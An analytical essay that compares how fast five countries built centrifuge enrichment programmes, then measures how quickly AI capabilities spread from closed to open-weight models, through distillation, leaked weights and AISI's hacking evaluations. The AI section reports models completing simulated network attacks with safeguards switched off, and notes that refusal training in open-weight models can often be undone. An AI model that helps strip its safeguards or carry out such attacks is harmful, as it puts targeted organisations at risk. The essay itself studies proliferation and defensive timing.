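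By 2025 the IAEA was calling Kangson an enrichment facility without qualification. In June of that year Grossi reported a new building at Yongbyon with dimensions and features similar to Kangson's. A year later North Korea effectively confirmed the suspicion that it was an enrichment plant, when state media published pictures of Kim visiting the building. The Straits Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* reports that the agency compared those pictures with satellite images taken during construction and identified the two-storey building as the second enrichment plant at Yongbyon. The photographs show cascades on both floors, and the agency thinks the building has room for up to 28.

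Nobody has published a count of the centrifuges. If each cascade held as many as those Hecker was told about, 28 cascades would hold about 9,300, more than four times as many as the 2010 plant. But cascades vary in size, the building may not be full, and photographs cannot show whether the centrifuges are running.

The IAEA's August 2026 report also found indications that the annex at Kangson had started operating in January. The agency has had no staff in North Korea since 2009, so no inspector has visited any of these buildings. It is more confident that the plants exist than about what they produce. This is reasonable, because a government might exaggerate its output but is unlikely to build several large halls as a bluff.

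In 2025 South Korea's unification minister, Chung Dong-young, said that the North was running four enrichment plants every day. The IAEA has publicly identified three, two at Yongbyon and one at Kangson. Chung may have been relying on intelligence about a fourth, or counting differently. On 18 November 2026 Grossi reported another extension to the original Yongbyon plant, which Hecker had visited. According to The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026), work began in mid-September and the outside was finished by late October.

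## What set the pace

Five governments tried to enrich uranium with centrifuge designs that came originally from the Netherlands or Germany. Pakistan succeeded in a little over two years, Iran took at least twelve, and Libya never succeeded.

### The intervals

The time to first enrichment runs from a government's first designs or parts to its first enriched uranium. The time to a working plant runs from the same starting point to sustained enrichment in production cascades. In the table, a question mark means that the evidence for a date is disputed or indirect, and the years in brackets count from the first designs or parts.

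| Country | First designs or parts | First enrichment | Working plant | Outside help | How it ended or stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | December 1975 | April 1978 (2.3 years) | 1979 to 1985? (3 to 10 years) | Khan's copied designs, parts from European firms | Nuclear-armed, programme continues |
| Iran | 1987 | 1999 to 2002? (12 to 15 years) | April 2006, first production-type cascade (19 years) | P-1 drawings and parts, incomplete P-2 drawings, advice | Interrupted 2003–2006; no known enrichment since the strikes of June 2025 |
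| North Korea | Mid- to late 1990s? | Unknown, probably before 2010 | By November 2010? (at most 11 to 15 years) | Sample P-1s and P-2s, coaching? | Still expanding in late 2026 |
| Libya | January 1991, then 1997 | None | None | 20 complete P-1s, parts, drawings | Interrupted by sanctions from 1992; given up in December 2003 |
| Iraq | 1987 (published design), mid-1988 (German drawings) | Test machines with UF6 by 1990 (2 to 3 years) | None | German engineers | Interrupted by war in January 1991 |

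Libya and Iraq never completed a working plant, so it would be a mistake to include their figures of 13 years and 4 years in an average. Those figures show only when their programmes stopped. Iraq's entry for first enrichment is also uncertain. *You Can’t Always Get What You Want* (Hibbs 2013), a review of a book by the political scientist Jacques Hymans, quotes Hymans's finding that the centrifuge effort had accumulated no enriched uranium by the end of the war. However, Iraq had run UF6 through single machines by then, so the tests may have enriched a little uranium that nobody collected.

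Iran's 19 years, from 1987 to April 2006, include the suspension that its government agreed with the Europeans, but without it the interval is about 17 years. The April 2006 cascade was in a pilot plant. If a working plant instead means the 18 cascades that Iran had in its main hall by November 2007, the interval is nearly 21 years.

North Korea's dates are the least certain. Israel Defense's *Unraveling North Korea's Centrifuge Program* puts the exchange with Khan in the mid-1990s, while Khan's letters suggest the late 1990s, and he once told a Pakistani general that he had supplied the North Koreans in the 1980s. If that is true, the interval could be over 20 years. The end date is no more certain, because November 2010 is when the North Koreans chose to show Hecker their plant, and they may have been enriching somewhere else for years.

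### The forecasts of 1960 and 1964

Levin and colleagues originally estimated that a country with little industry would need about eight years to go from having access to a working centrifuge to making its first weapons material. In 1964 they raised the estimate to nine years. Pakistan, one of their examples of such a country, took nine or ten.

Treating the other four as members of the same class favors the forecast in some cases and counts against it in others. On that assumption, Iran should have had weapons material by 1995 or 1996, but by its own account it had not yet put gas into a centrifuge by then. It first enriched uranium to 60% in 2021, after 34 years. In early 2023 the IAEA reported particles enriched to 83.7% at Fordow, which Iran called unintended fluctuations, but inspectors found no stock above 60%. Iraq should have had the material in 1996 or 1997, and its own planners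 hoped for the mid-1990s. For Libya, counting from 1997, the forecast date fell two or three years after it gave up its program. North Korea should have had the material in the early to middle 2000s, roughly what the CIA told Congress in 2002, but nobody outside the country knows whether it did.

The forecast was about right for Pakistan and badly wrong for Iran. It was never tested in Iraq or, on the later starting date, in Libya. Levin and colleagues estimated how long the work takes when somebody is doing it. They had no way to allow for a government that would buy the drawings and then assign only three people to work on them, as Iran's did.

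They also expected a country of this class to find it hard to build a completely secret plant, according to the National Security Archive. American intelligence knew about Kahuta within four years, and an exile group exposed Natanz before it had enriched any uranium. But inspectors who regularly visited Iraq before 1991 missed its programme, and Yongbyon's centrifuges surprised even Hecker.

### Kemp's case that technology stopped being the barrier

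The simplest explanation for slow progress is that centrifuge builders need special metals and precise machine tools, which governments restricted. Kemp's 2014 study is the most serious challenge to this explanation.

Milan (2025), in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, quotes Kemp's comparison of two plants. The wartime diffusion plant at Oak Ridge employed some 12,000 people at its peak, covered forty-four acres under one roof, and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, Kemp writes, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant able to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. It would fit in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator, and in 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million.

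He argues that the basic centrifuge is still a 1960s design, while countries' industrial abilities have improved. Making one took state-of-the-art engineering in the 1950s, when the United States built its policy around denying the technology, but ordinary industry has since become capable of it. According to *3 Questions*, an MIT News interview with him, the study covered the history of 21 centrifuge programmes and the technical requirements of the centrifuge itself. It drew on interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. He concluded that the technical barrier had slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s.

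Accounts of the study give different totals because they count different things.

- Twenty-one is the number of programmes.
- Twenty is the number of countries in Kemp's abstract, so one country presumably had two programmes.
- Fourteen, in Nextgov's *Expert*, is the number of countries that acquired centrifuges with "a minimum of technical and human resources", an effort Kemp thinks many or most developing countries could match.
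- Thirteen comes from Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*. He is a former British ambassador to the IAEA, and this is his figure for the states that built enrichment facilities without outside help. He adds that several of the other seven could have gone it alone.

The last two totals need not agree, since a small programme may still have had help.

The teams could be tiny. Australia's programme began with one chemical engineer and one mechanical engineer, and had three to six researchers working on the centrifuge in its first three years. Estimates of the staff in Brazil's programme range from about ten to twenty. The shortest time is still the fifteen months taken by the fifteen-person Oak Ridge team of 1960.

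If almost any country can do this, export restrictions cannot explain why so few countries have nuclear weapons. Kemp infers that most countries do not want the bomb enough. Italy and Sweden, for example, both developed centrifuges and went no further. He therefore wants governments to reduce the desire for the bomb by easing security threats and stigmatizing leaders who seek it, as has largely happened with chemical weapons.

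The twenty countries are convincing evidence that a small team can get a first centrifuge working, but weaker evidence about building plants. Brazil's programme eventually employed 100 to 150 people and had cost about $250 million by 2005, over ten times Kemp's figure for a small plant, although that sum includes decades of development. Italy and Sweden are also industrial countries, and in 1960 Levin and colleagues had put Sweden in their top class. Extending such cases to "most developing countries" is an inference. In addition, people in a programme that counts as independent could still have read Zippe's published reports, which described a working machine in detail.

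Critics of Kemp's title tend to miss his concessions that controls do limit the spread of high-performance centrifuges and of other routes to a bomb, and that a state still has to know how to run a research programme. He thinks Libya, and possibly Iraq, lacked that knowledge.

### What the controls did

The main opposing case comes from the work of David Albright, whose institute has documented illicit nuclear purchases for decades. He and Hinderstein doubted that Pakistan could have built centrifuges without foreign suppliers. On this view, export controls delay programmes, expose them, and make them more expensive.

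Buying abroad exposed some centrifuge programmes. A law student in Tilburg could write about Pakistan's steel tubes because a Dutch firm had made thousands of them. Hibbs reports that Iraq's reliance on black-market suppliers opened its programme to foreign scrutiny. The interception of Libya's parts gave the Americans evidence that Pakistan could not dismiss. Kemp says a government could make everything at home from ordinary materials, and one that did so would not have been exposed in these ways. But the governments that most wanted a bomb in these years all bought abroad, and they probably had some reason to.

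The extra cost of buying from an illegal network, which customers could not sue, is also well documented. Iran paid for rejected P-1 centrifuge parts and had to ask for replacements, and Libya paid for workshop materials that never arrived.

The delay caused by controls is harder to establish. Jenkins reports that Kemp himself accepts that controls make the work more difficult, because they force a state to develop the centrifuge at home and spend time finding its faults. This does slow a state down, and it may have delayed Iran by years, but nobody has produced a good estimate for any of the five countries.

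The timing makes it hard to argue that export controls set the overall pace. Pakistan fits this explanation, since it bought most of what it needed before the control lists covered it and progressed quickly. But Iran's slowest years, from 1987 to 1993, mostly came before the dual-use controls of 1992, at a time when Iraq was buying similar equipment with little trouble. Libya is stronger evidence against the explanation. It received twenty complete centrifuges, so it could start testing without a rotor workshop, but it had still not enriched any uranium when it gave up its program six years later.

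Controls explain the pace better for the P-2, because Tradefin failed to make the machine's steel rotors and Iran's contractor did not try. Iran tested its own version with uranium thirteen years after it received the drawings, though it says nobody worked on them for the first six. Kemp grants that controls work for this part of the technology.

The earliest attempt at denial, in 1954, blocked less capable machines. The German centrifuges that Washington kept from Brazil would have needed many years to make enough HEU for one bomb, according to the National Security Archive (2015).

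### Skill that the drawings left out

Libya's failure and Iran's loss of rotors are what one would expect if tacit knowledge set the pace. Libya's technicians had machines and manuals but no practical training, and Iran lost the rotors before its technicians learned to wear gloves.

Iraq, by contrast, was running single machines on UF6 about two years after Stemmler and Schaab brought their drawings and, more usefully, their experience. The Soviet programme had also gained from the experience of foreign experts, though they were captives. Nuclear Engineering International cites analysts who thought that German scientists' help with centrifuges and other nuclear technology sped up the Soviet weapons effort by perhaps five to ten years. That rough estimate covers many kinds of help, so it doesn't measure what a centrifuge expert alone contributed.

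Pakistan fits the pattern less well. Alam's group supplied much of the skill that Khan's blueprints left out, which they learned by building prototypes for about two years.

The teams in Kemp's independent programmes must also have learned by building machines and watching them fail, since nobody came to teach them. Tacit knowledge is therefore unlikely to be a permanent barrier. A capable team will acquire it this way in a few years, but a team that buys finished machines may never acquire it, and buying too much was part of Libya's mistake.

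### How governments ran their programmes

In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), Hymans points out that later nuclear weapons programmes have been slower than earlier ones, though they should have been faster if the bomb has become easier to build. He lists 17 projects in which a government decided to build nuclear weapons. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began in 1970 or later, only three had succeeded by the time he wrote, and those three took about 17 years on average.

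Hymans attributes the slowdown mainly to poor management. Scientists do good work when their leaders respect their professional judgment, which tends to happen in states with solid, rule-bound institutions. Most of the later attempts came from what he calls "neo-patrimonial" states, whose authoritarian and politicised bureaucracies stifle professional work. In Keck's *Jacques E. C. Hymans* (2012), an interview, he says that export controls and inspections have had an effect in recent years, but that the main cause lies inside the states themselves.

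Iraq is his central example of failure. By Hibbs's account of the book, Saddam Hussein's relative Hussein Kamel took over the weapons project in May 1987, abruptly dropped electromagnetic separation in favour of centrifuges, and frightened the scientists with impossible deadlines. The project spent a billion dollars and produced nothing. His example of success is China, where Nie Rongzhen, a gifted organiser, protected the scientists from politics and had a bomb ready to test after about half a decade.

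The averages are weaker evidence about centrifuges than they appear to be. They measure the time from a decision to build the bomb to a first test, or to putting untested weapons into service. The 17-year figure is the average of South Africa's 5 years, Pakistan's 18 and North Korea's 29. Pakistan's 18 years run from 1972 to 1990, though Kahuta had made enough HEU for a weapon by the mid-1980s. North Korea's 29 years end with the 2009 test, which Keck describes as probably a plutonium device, so that figure probably measures a different technology. Without North Korea, the average is 11.5 years, from two cases. Hymans himself says that all such lists are unreliable, although he finds the same trend in others.

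Reviewers of the book raised further doubts in McAllister, Chase and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (2013). Matthew Fuhrmann, a political scientist at Texas A&M University, pointed out that the Soviet Union was neo-patrimonial yet ran one of the fastest weapons programmes ever. Gaurav Kampani of Cornell University argued that Saddam mostly left his scientists alone from 1981 to 1987 and that they still made little progress. He blamed Jaafar, the chief scientist, for sticking with a poor technical choice and keeping his teams from talking to each other. He also thought Hymans had neglected Iraq's shortage of skilled people and its weak industry, and asked why the same regime had succeeded with missiles and chemical weapons.

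The centrifuge dates add to Kampani's case. Iraq's centrifuge work sped up only after Kamel took over, and within three years Iraq was testing machines on UF6. Kamel may have wrecked the larger project, but his judgment of enrichment methods seems reasonable.

A bigger difficulty is that all five countries in the table appear on Fuhrmann's list of regimes with neo-patrimonial tendencies. The type of state therefore cannot explain why Pakistan needed 2.3 years and Iran 12, though differences in how each programme was run might. Bhutto gave Khan his own laboratory and kept other officials out of it, which is close to the autonomy Hymans recommends. Pakistan slowed down later, and in 1981 Khan fell out with Alam, his design director. The quarrel also fits Hymans's argument, but it does not account for a slowdown of several years.

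Management is most convincing as an explanation for Libya, where even Kemp accepts it. It explains North Korea less well. In the August 2012 interview, nearly two years after Hecker saw the centrifuge halls at Yongbyon, Hymans thought it imprudent to assume that North Korea had much HEU until the country proved it. He was right that nobody had proof, but North Korea has since built at least two more enrichment plants without becoming any less authoritarian.

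Even a well-run programme can be quick at one task and slow at another. Open Nuclear Network's *DPRK Comparison to Historical and Current Nuclear Programmes* (2026) points out that China, Hymans's model of good management, struggled for decades with one later refinement in weapon design.

### How badly they wanted it

Iran is the best evidence that weak demand slowed progress. It had three researchers for six years and advanced quickly once it added staff. The 2003 suspension was also a political choice.

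Pakistan's government wanted the bomb urgently because it had lost a war to India in 1971 and India had since tested a nuclear device. Fuhrmann thinks Hymans dismissed urgency too early as an explanation for a programme's pace. He finds it hard to account for the speed of the Manhattan Project without the Second World War, and suggests that Brazil's programme slackened when the country felt safer. Hymans had anticipated this objection by citing France, India and Israel, where officials kept the work moving while leaders had doubts. Those are fair exceptions, but they show only that a programme can survive a hesitant leader, and an eager one could still make a difference.

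Libya is harder to classify. Its government ordered 10,000 centrifuges and paid for many of them, so it was willing to spend money, but it was less willing, or less able, to find and keep the engineers it needed. Whether that counts as weak demand or bad management depends partly on how one defines demand.

Outsiders often judge how much a government wanted the bomb by how fast its program moved, then explain the speed by how much it wanted the bomb. Staff numbers and budgets avoid this circular reasoning because a government decides on them before anyone knows the result.

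### Evidence that would decide between them

Each explanation would leave different traces in a programme's own files:

- Workshop logs would show why machines stood idle. If the engineers were waiting for a part that a supplier had refused to sell, controls caused the delay. If they had every part and the rotors kept crashing, they lacked skill.
- Staff lists and budgets, year by year, would show whether progress followed effort.
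- Personnel files and internal reports would reveal bad management, through sudden dismissals, rival teams on the same problem, and claims of success that the test data contradict.

Inspectors have some of this information for Iran, including the questions Iranian staff asked the network and what they said about staffing. They have none for North Korea. Pakistan's files exist but are closed.

Changes within one programme are better evidence than comparisons between countries, because more stays the same. Iraq sped up after German engineers arrived in 1988, and Iran after it added staff in about 1997. Other factors may have contributed, since Iraq's leaders were also pushing harder by then and Iran had 500 sets of parts to practise on, but both cases suggest that staffing affected the pace. Comparisons between countries are even harder when they span decades. Kaplow observes in *The Changing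 Face of Nuclear Proliferation* (2024) that most research treats the causes of proliferation as constant since 1945, even though the technology has become easier to get. A workshop in Tehran in 1999 could buy better tools than one in Kahuta in 1976, but still took longer.

The evidence so far suggests that the time to first enrichment depended mostly on how many engineers a programme had and how experienced they were. Governments decided the number of engineers, so demand and management mattered mainly through their effect on staffing. Controlled materials mattered more later, when a programme needed faster machines or thousands of them. Evidence that Iran had a second, well-staffed team in the early 1990s would change this ranking.

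### Did Khan's help speed anyone up?

Political scientists disagree about the value of foreign help in general. Matthew Kroenig has found statistical support for the common-sense view that states with more capacity to make nuclear weapons, whether from outside assistance or their own industry, are more likely to get them. Alexander Montgomery has argued that assistance can also hold a programme back. He was an early critic of "proliferation determinism", the belief that anyone who wants a bomb can now get one, and Hymans cites him for the phrase.

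Kroenig's finding is about whether a state gets the bomb and provides little evidence on how long it takes, so both men could be right.

Hymans's view is closer to Montgomery's. He told Keck that a well-run project like the Manhattan Project gains a great deal from foreigners, but a badly run one gains less and may suffer. His example is Yugoslavia, where scientists did not want to lose their valued contacts with Western laboratories by working on a bomb. Fuhrmann, who has written a book arguing that civil nuclear assistance encourages proliferation, struggled to think of a second country where this had happened. He wrote that India plainly gained from foreign help, and that Iraq, Iran, Libya and North Korea would probably have done better with more trained people.

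Their disagreement is about open, civil assistance. Scientists would not have emigrated to Dubai to do research, so Khan's help could harm his customers only in other ways, chiefly by leaving them with bad parts and a design that was already going out of use.

Iran chose a complicated old centrifuge because that was what the network sold, and spent years working with components that Pakistan had probably thrown out. Decades later, when Iran had better designs of its own, about a third of its installed centrifuges were still IR-1s, each with less than a fifth of the enrichment capacity of an IR-2m. A team that had started from Zippe's published reports might have chosen a simpler machine and understood it better, which is close to Montgomery's worry.

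Iran's three researchers might not have been any faster using only the open literature, which they had searched from 1985 before deciding to buy from Khan's network. The drawings gave them one design to concentrate on, and by 2013 Iran had built 19,000 machines from it. Khan's help probably saved Iran some time at the start and reduced its output afterwards. The help looks more valuable for North Korea. If Musharraf was right about the P-2 samples, the North Koreans may have been able to skip the P-1 for production, since the plant Hecker saw appears to have used the better P-2.

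Levin and colleagues guessed in 1964 that good design knowledge would save a country with some industry two or three years. Nothing in these five cases suggests that Khan's customers saved more than that. Iraq saved more time with the help of engineers who stayed to explain what was going wrong. Khan's network rarely offered that kind of help.

### What "three decades" measures

People often say that centrifuge technology took three decades to spread. They are counting from Khan's copying in the mid-1970s to the seizure of the *BBC China* in October 2003, a little under 28 years after he flew home.

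For most of those years, nobody was trying to transfer the technology. Khan had been back in Pakistan for eleven years before his associates made their first sale to Iran. Libya turned him down in 1984 and did not receive its first complete centrifuges until 1997. The intervals between customers depended on who wanted to buy, what Khan had to sell, and how long governments that knew about him waited before acting.

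The three decades span successive transfers and the gaps between them, and would have been shorter if Libya's government had accepted the first offer. They don't show how long one determined state needs once it has the designs. Pakistan is the only completed case of that kind, and it needed a little over two years to enrich its first uranium and nine or ten to make enough for a bomb.

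## How fast AI capability spreads, 2022–2026

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a developer adjusts by training the model on text and other data. Training a leading model takes many thousands of specialised chips. The developer saves the trained weights as a computer file, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model without repeating the training.

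Most of the strongest models are closed, meaning the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access. Other developers publish open-weight models, which anyone may download. In 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by roughly three to seven months, depending on who measured and how.

### Four ways to acquire a capability

| Route | What the recipient ends up with | What it still needs |
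|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights, by release or theft | The working model, for good | Chips and power to run it, people who can set it up |
| Independent development | Its own model, and a team that can build the next one | Researchers, data, and chips for training |
| Distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) | Its own model, with some of the other's abilities | A model to start from, access to the other model, chips for training |
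| Paid access | Answers, for as long as the provider agrees | Money and the provider's permission |

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers in the file). According to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, the release included software for running the model and a 47-page technical report, and the licence puts commercial conditions on companies that sell the model as a service. Even at half a byte per number, the file would fill 1.4 terabytes, nearly ninety times the memory of an ordinary laptop. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model's download page for Dell customers, lists a server with Nvidia's B300 chips as suitable for running it.

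A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, discusses in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw the model, but publishing the weights removes all of these options. Users can also often undo the training that makes an open-weight model refuse harmful requests. The benefit to users is that they can keep their data private and rely on a model that nobody can change or discontinue.

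Weights can also leak. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and someone posted them online within about a week.

Independent development costs the most, but it lets the developer improve the model and build another. Because others can develop a capability independently, one company's restraint may not hold it back for long. Anthropic, an American AI company, limited access to its Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because the model was skilled at hacking. A commentary from RUSI, a British defence institute, warned against treating Mythos as an isolated breakthrough, because OpenAI already had a specialised cyber model and the Chinese company 360 had reported progress with its own system for finding software flaws.

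Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, falls somewhere between copying a model and building one independently. In March 2023 a Stanford group trained a small Llama model on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model, for less than $600. The result, Alpaca, answered simple requests much as OpenAI's model did. But two months later, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al.) found that such models copied the original's style much better than its factual accuracy, and improved little on tasks the examples did not cover.

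Developers now distil on a much larger scale. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic competes with these companies, and the number of exchanges does not show how much their models gained. Still, the accusation illustrates a weakness of selling access to a model, because buyers can train their own models on the answers.

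### How far behind the open models are

The gap between closed and open models was once much longer. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, and Meta released an open model of the same size, OPT-175B, two years later. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* compares models on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. On these tasks, open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which works through a problem at length before answering. Four months later DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight model of the same type, though it did not fully catch up.

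Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson made the most detailed general estimate for 2026, in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, written for the research group Epoch AI. They used Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) into one score. The calculation has three steps:

1. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, find the highest-scoring open-weight model available.
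2. Look back for the latest date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better than that one.
3. Count the days in between, and average the result over the whole period.

The estimated lag depends on how "significantly" is defined. Index scores are uncertain, so Edwards and Emberson resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated the index each time. They counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations, which gives an average lag of four months. If the open model's best-estimate score has to be higher, the average lag is six months.

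For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index. That is above OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025), so by these scores alone it was about five months behind. But each score is uncertain by several points, and a rule that allows for this may count Kimi K2.6 as level with Gemini 3 Pro, which would shorten the lag.

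The average gap in score was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. This suggests a longer lag than the headline figure of four months. An open model might be as good as a closed one after four months, but the six-month estimate is probably a better guide to when it is.

Epoch AI had earlier estimated an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025, with a gap of about 7 points. The increase from three months to four is smaller than the difference between the two rules, so it is weak evidence that the lag is growing. Some waits, such as the one for GPT-4, were also much longer than the average.

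Another simple method is to take a new open model's score and find when a closed model first reached it. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) did this with a different index and found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months. By then, the best closed model scored 60, compared with GLM-5.2's 51. This method measures the lag on the day an open model comes out, when it is shortest, while Epoch's average also includes the weeks when closed models improve and no better open model appears.

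AISI's estimate covers only hacking skills. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a technically minded novice could do to ones that need an expert with ten years' experience, and allowed five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. AISI also tested them on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

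| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2023 to October 2025 | General index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General index | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 on another general index | 3.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | The 32-step simulated attack | Just under 7 months for GLM-5.2, over 7 for DeepSeek V4-Pro |

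Overall, AISI found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. The seven-month figure is for GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far in the simulated attack than a model released seven months earlier that was not among the leaders, so its lag on that test was more than seven months. The gap was wider on long tasks, such as the simulated attacks, than on short ones, but AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

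Benchmark scores probably make open models look closer to closed ones than they are. Edwards and Emberson cite evidence that open models do worse than closed ones on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise public test scores. Closed developers also don't always release their best models, and comparisons leave out models that outsiders can't test. Open models lagged by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, which is listed under Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

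Other errors make open models look less capable than they are. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get their best performance. Testers also often run open models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can lower the scores.

### A restricted skill and how long it stayed rare

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished it by May.

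In June, the security writer Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open models had come close enough to make limits on access pointless. This was premature, since GLM-5.2, then the best open model for hacking, reached step 11 of the 32 on average.

That summer, Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones attack in one of ten attempts. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran the test together, published the results on 23 July and updated them on 12 August (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Moonshot later released the model's weights (TechInformed). An open-weight model therefore followed Mythos Preview by about four months at most.

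One success in ten is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The best closed models succeeded in six or seven out of ten attempts. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. But an attacker can try again, and if each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 65%.

The gap was wider on a test of turning known flaws in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. The strongest closed models achieved the most serious result, full control over what the target runs, in an average of 20 of 41 cases, while Kimi K3 achieved it in none. The Decoder suggested that distillation, or training on other models' outputs, might explain the shortfall. That would fit Gudibande and colleagues' 2023 findings, but nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of Kimi K3's training relied on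 distillation.

A second evaluator, Irregular, found similarly mixed results. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to complete any of the company's multi-stage attack scenarios.

The Last Ones has no defenders and has a planted route in, so finishing it shows that a model can attack a small, badly protected network. AISI has since built a harder simulation, Zero Energy, with stronger protections and no planted route. AISI reported on 1 December that two closed OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a run with GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours and cost about $168. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending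 the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended. AISI has not yet tested other developers' models on Zero Energy, so the lag for this harder skill is unknown.

By November, two companies were reporting smaller gaps than AISI had found in July. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* reports that a DeepSeek model completed an average of 73% of the tasks on two simulated corporate networks built by the testing company Vals, compared with 81% for OpenAI's Daybreak, which only trusted partners can use. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a test of finding flaws in web applications, in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run and beat all five closed models. Those five included GPT-5.6 Sol but no Anthropic model, so the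 result does not show that DeepSeek matches the best closed models.

AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. For The Last Ones, the lag was about four months, which is short for an organisation that has to replace old systems.

### Why catching up gets cheaper

Developers keep finding ways to train a model of given ability with less computation. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, and their estimates of its speed differ widely. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, a nearly threefold reduction each year. Their *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) gave higher estimates, which it described as broadly consistent with the earlier work. The same month, Aaron Scher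 of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI safety group, argued in *Catch-up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* that the rate for reproducing an existing capability could be twenty times the 2024 estimate.

Suppose a model costs $100 million to train today. Two years from now, training an equally good one would cost about $11 million if the cost fell by a factor of 3 each year, or about $28,000 if it fell by a factor of 60.

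Part of the disagreement is about what to compare, and Epoch's model table contains examples that support both answers. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, and the June 2023 version scored 121.8 on its index. DeepSeek-V3, released eighteen months after that version, scored 133.1 with less than a sixth of the computation. The computation needed therefore fell by about 3.4x a year, or more if the higher score is taken into account. Google's small Gemma 2 9B, released in June 2024, scored 119.5 with about a fiftieth of GPT-4's computation. This implies a fall of 20x to 50x a year, depending on whether the starting point is GPT-4's original release in March 2023 or the June version.

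DeepSeek-V3 was a large model meant to compete with the leading models, while Google built Gemma to be small and trained it partly on a larger model's outputs. Estimates of catch-up progress are based on the cheapest model that reaches an old level, so they include the benefit of distillation, whose cost fell on whoever trained the larger model. They also include gains from tuning small models to do well on benchmarks. Scher's figure may therefore be about right for the cost of matching an old score and much too high for the cost of building a leading model. A developer trying to reach the frontier benefits less from improvements because the companies already there use them too.

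Using a model has also become cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found in *The Price of Progress* (November 2025) that the price of a given level of benchmark performance was falling by 5x to 10x a year. Competition and better chips account for part of the fall. The researchers attributed about 3x a year to better algorithms, after looking only at open models, where competition leaves little profit to cut, and removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

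In AISI's tests, the savings were large on some tasks. On tasks that both models always solved, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model from five months earlier. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, compared with $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6. These are advertised prices, which include any profit or loss the seller takes. Low prices also help defenders, who can afford to check more of their own systems.

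### What still slows it down

Training a leading model from scratch takes far more hardware than running a downloaded one. Epoch estimates that training DeepSeek V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations and, more speculatively, that training Grok 4, from the American company xAI, took 5 × 10²⁶. Nvidia's H100, a standard training chip of 2023 and 2024, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers might get 40% of that in practice. At this rate, DeepSeek would have needed about 3,000 H100s for three months, and xAI about 160,000. These figures leave out experiments and failed runs, which can add a great deal to the total.

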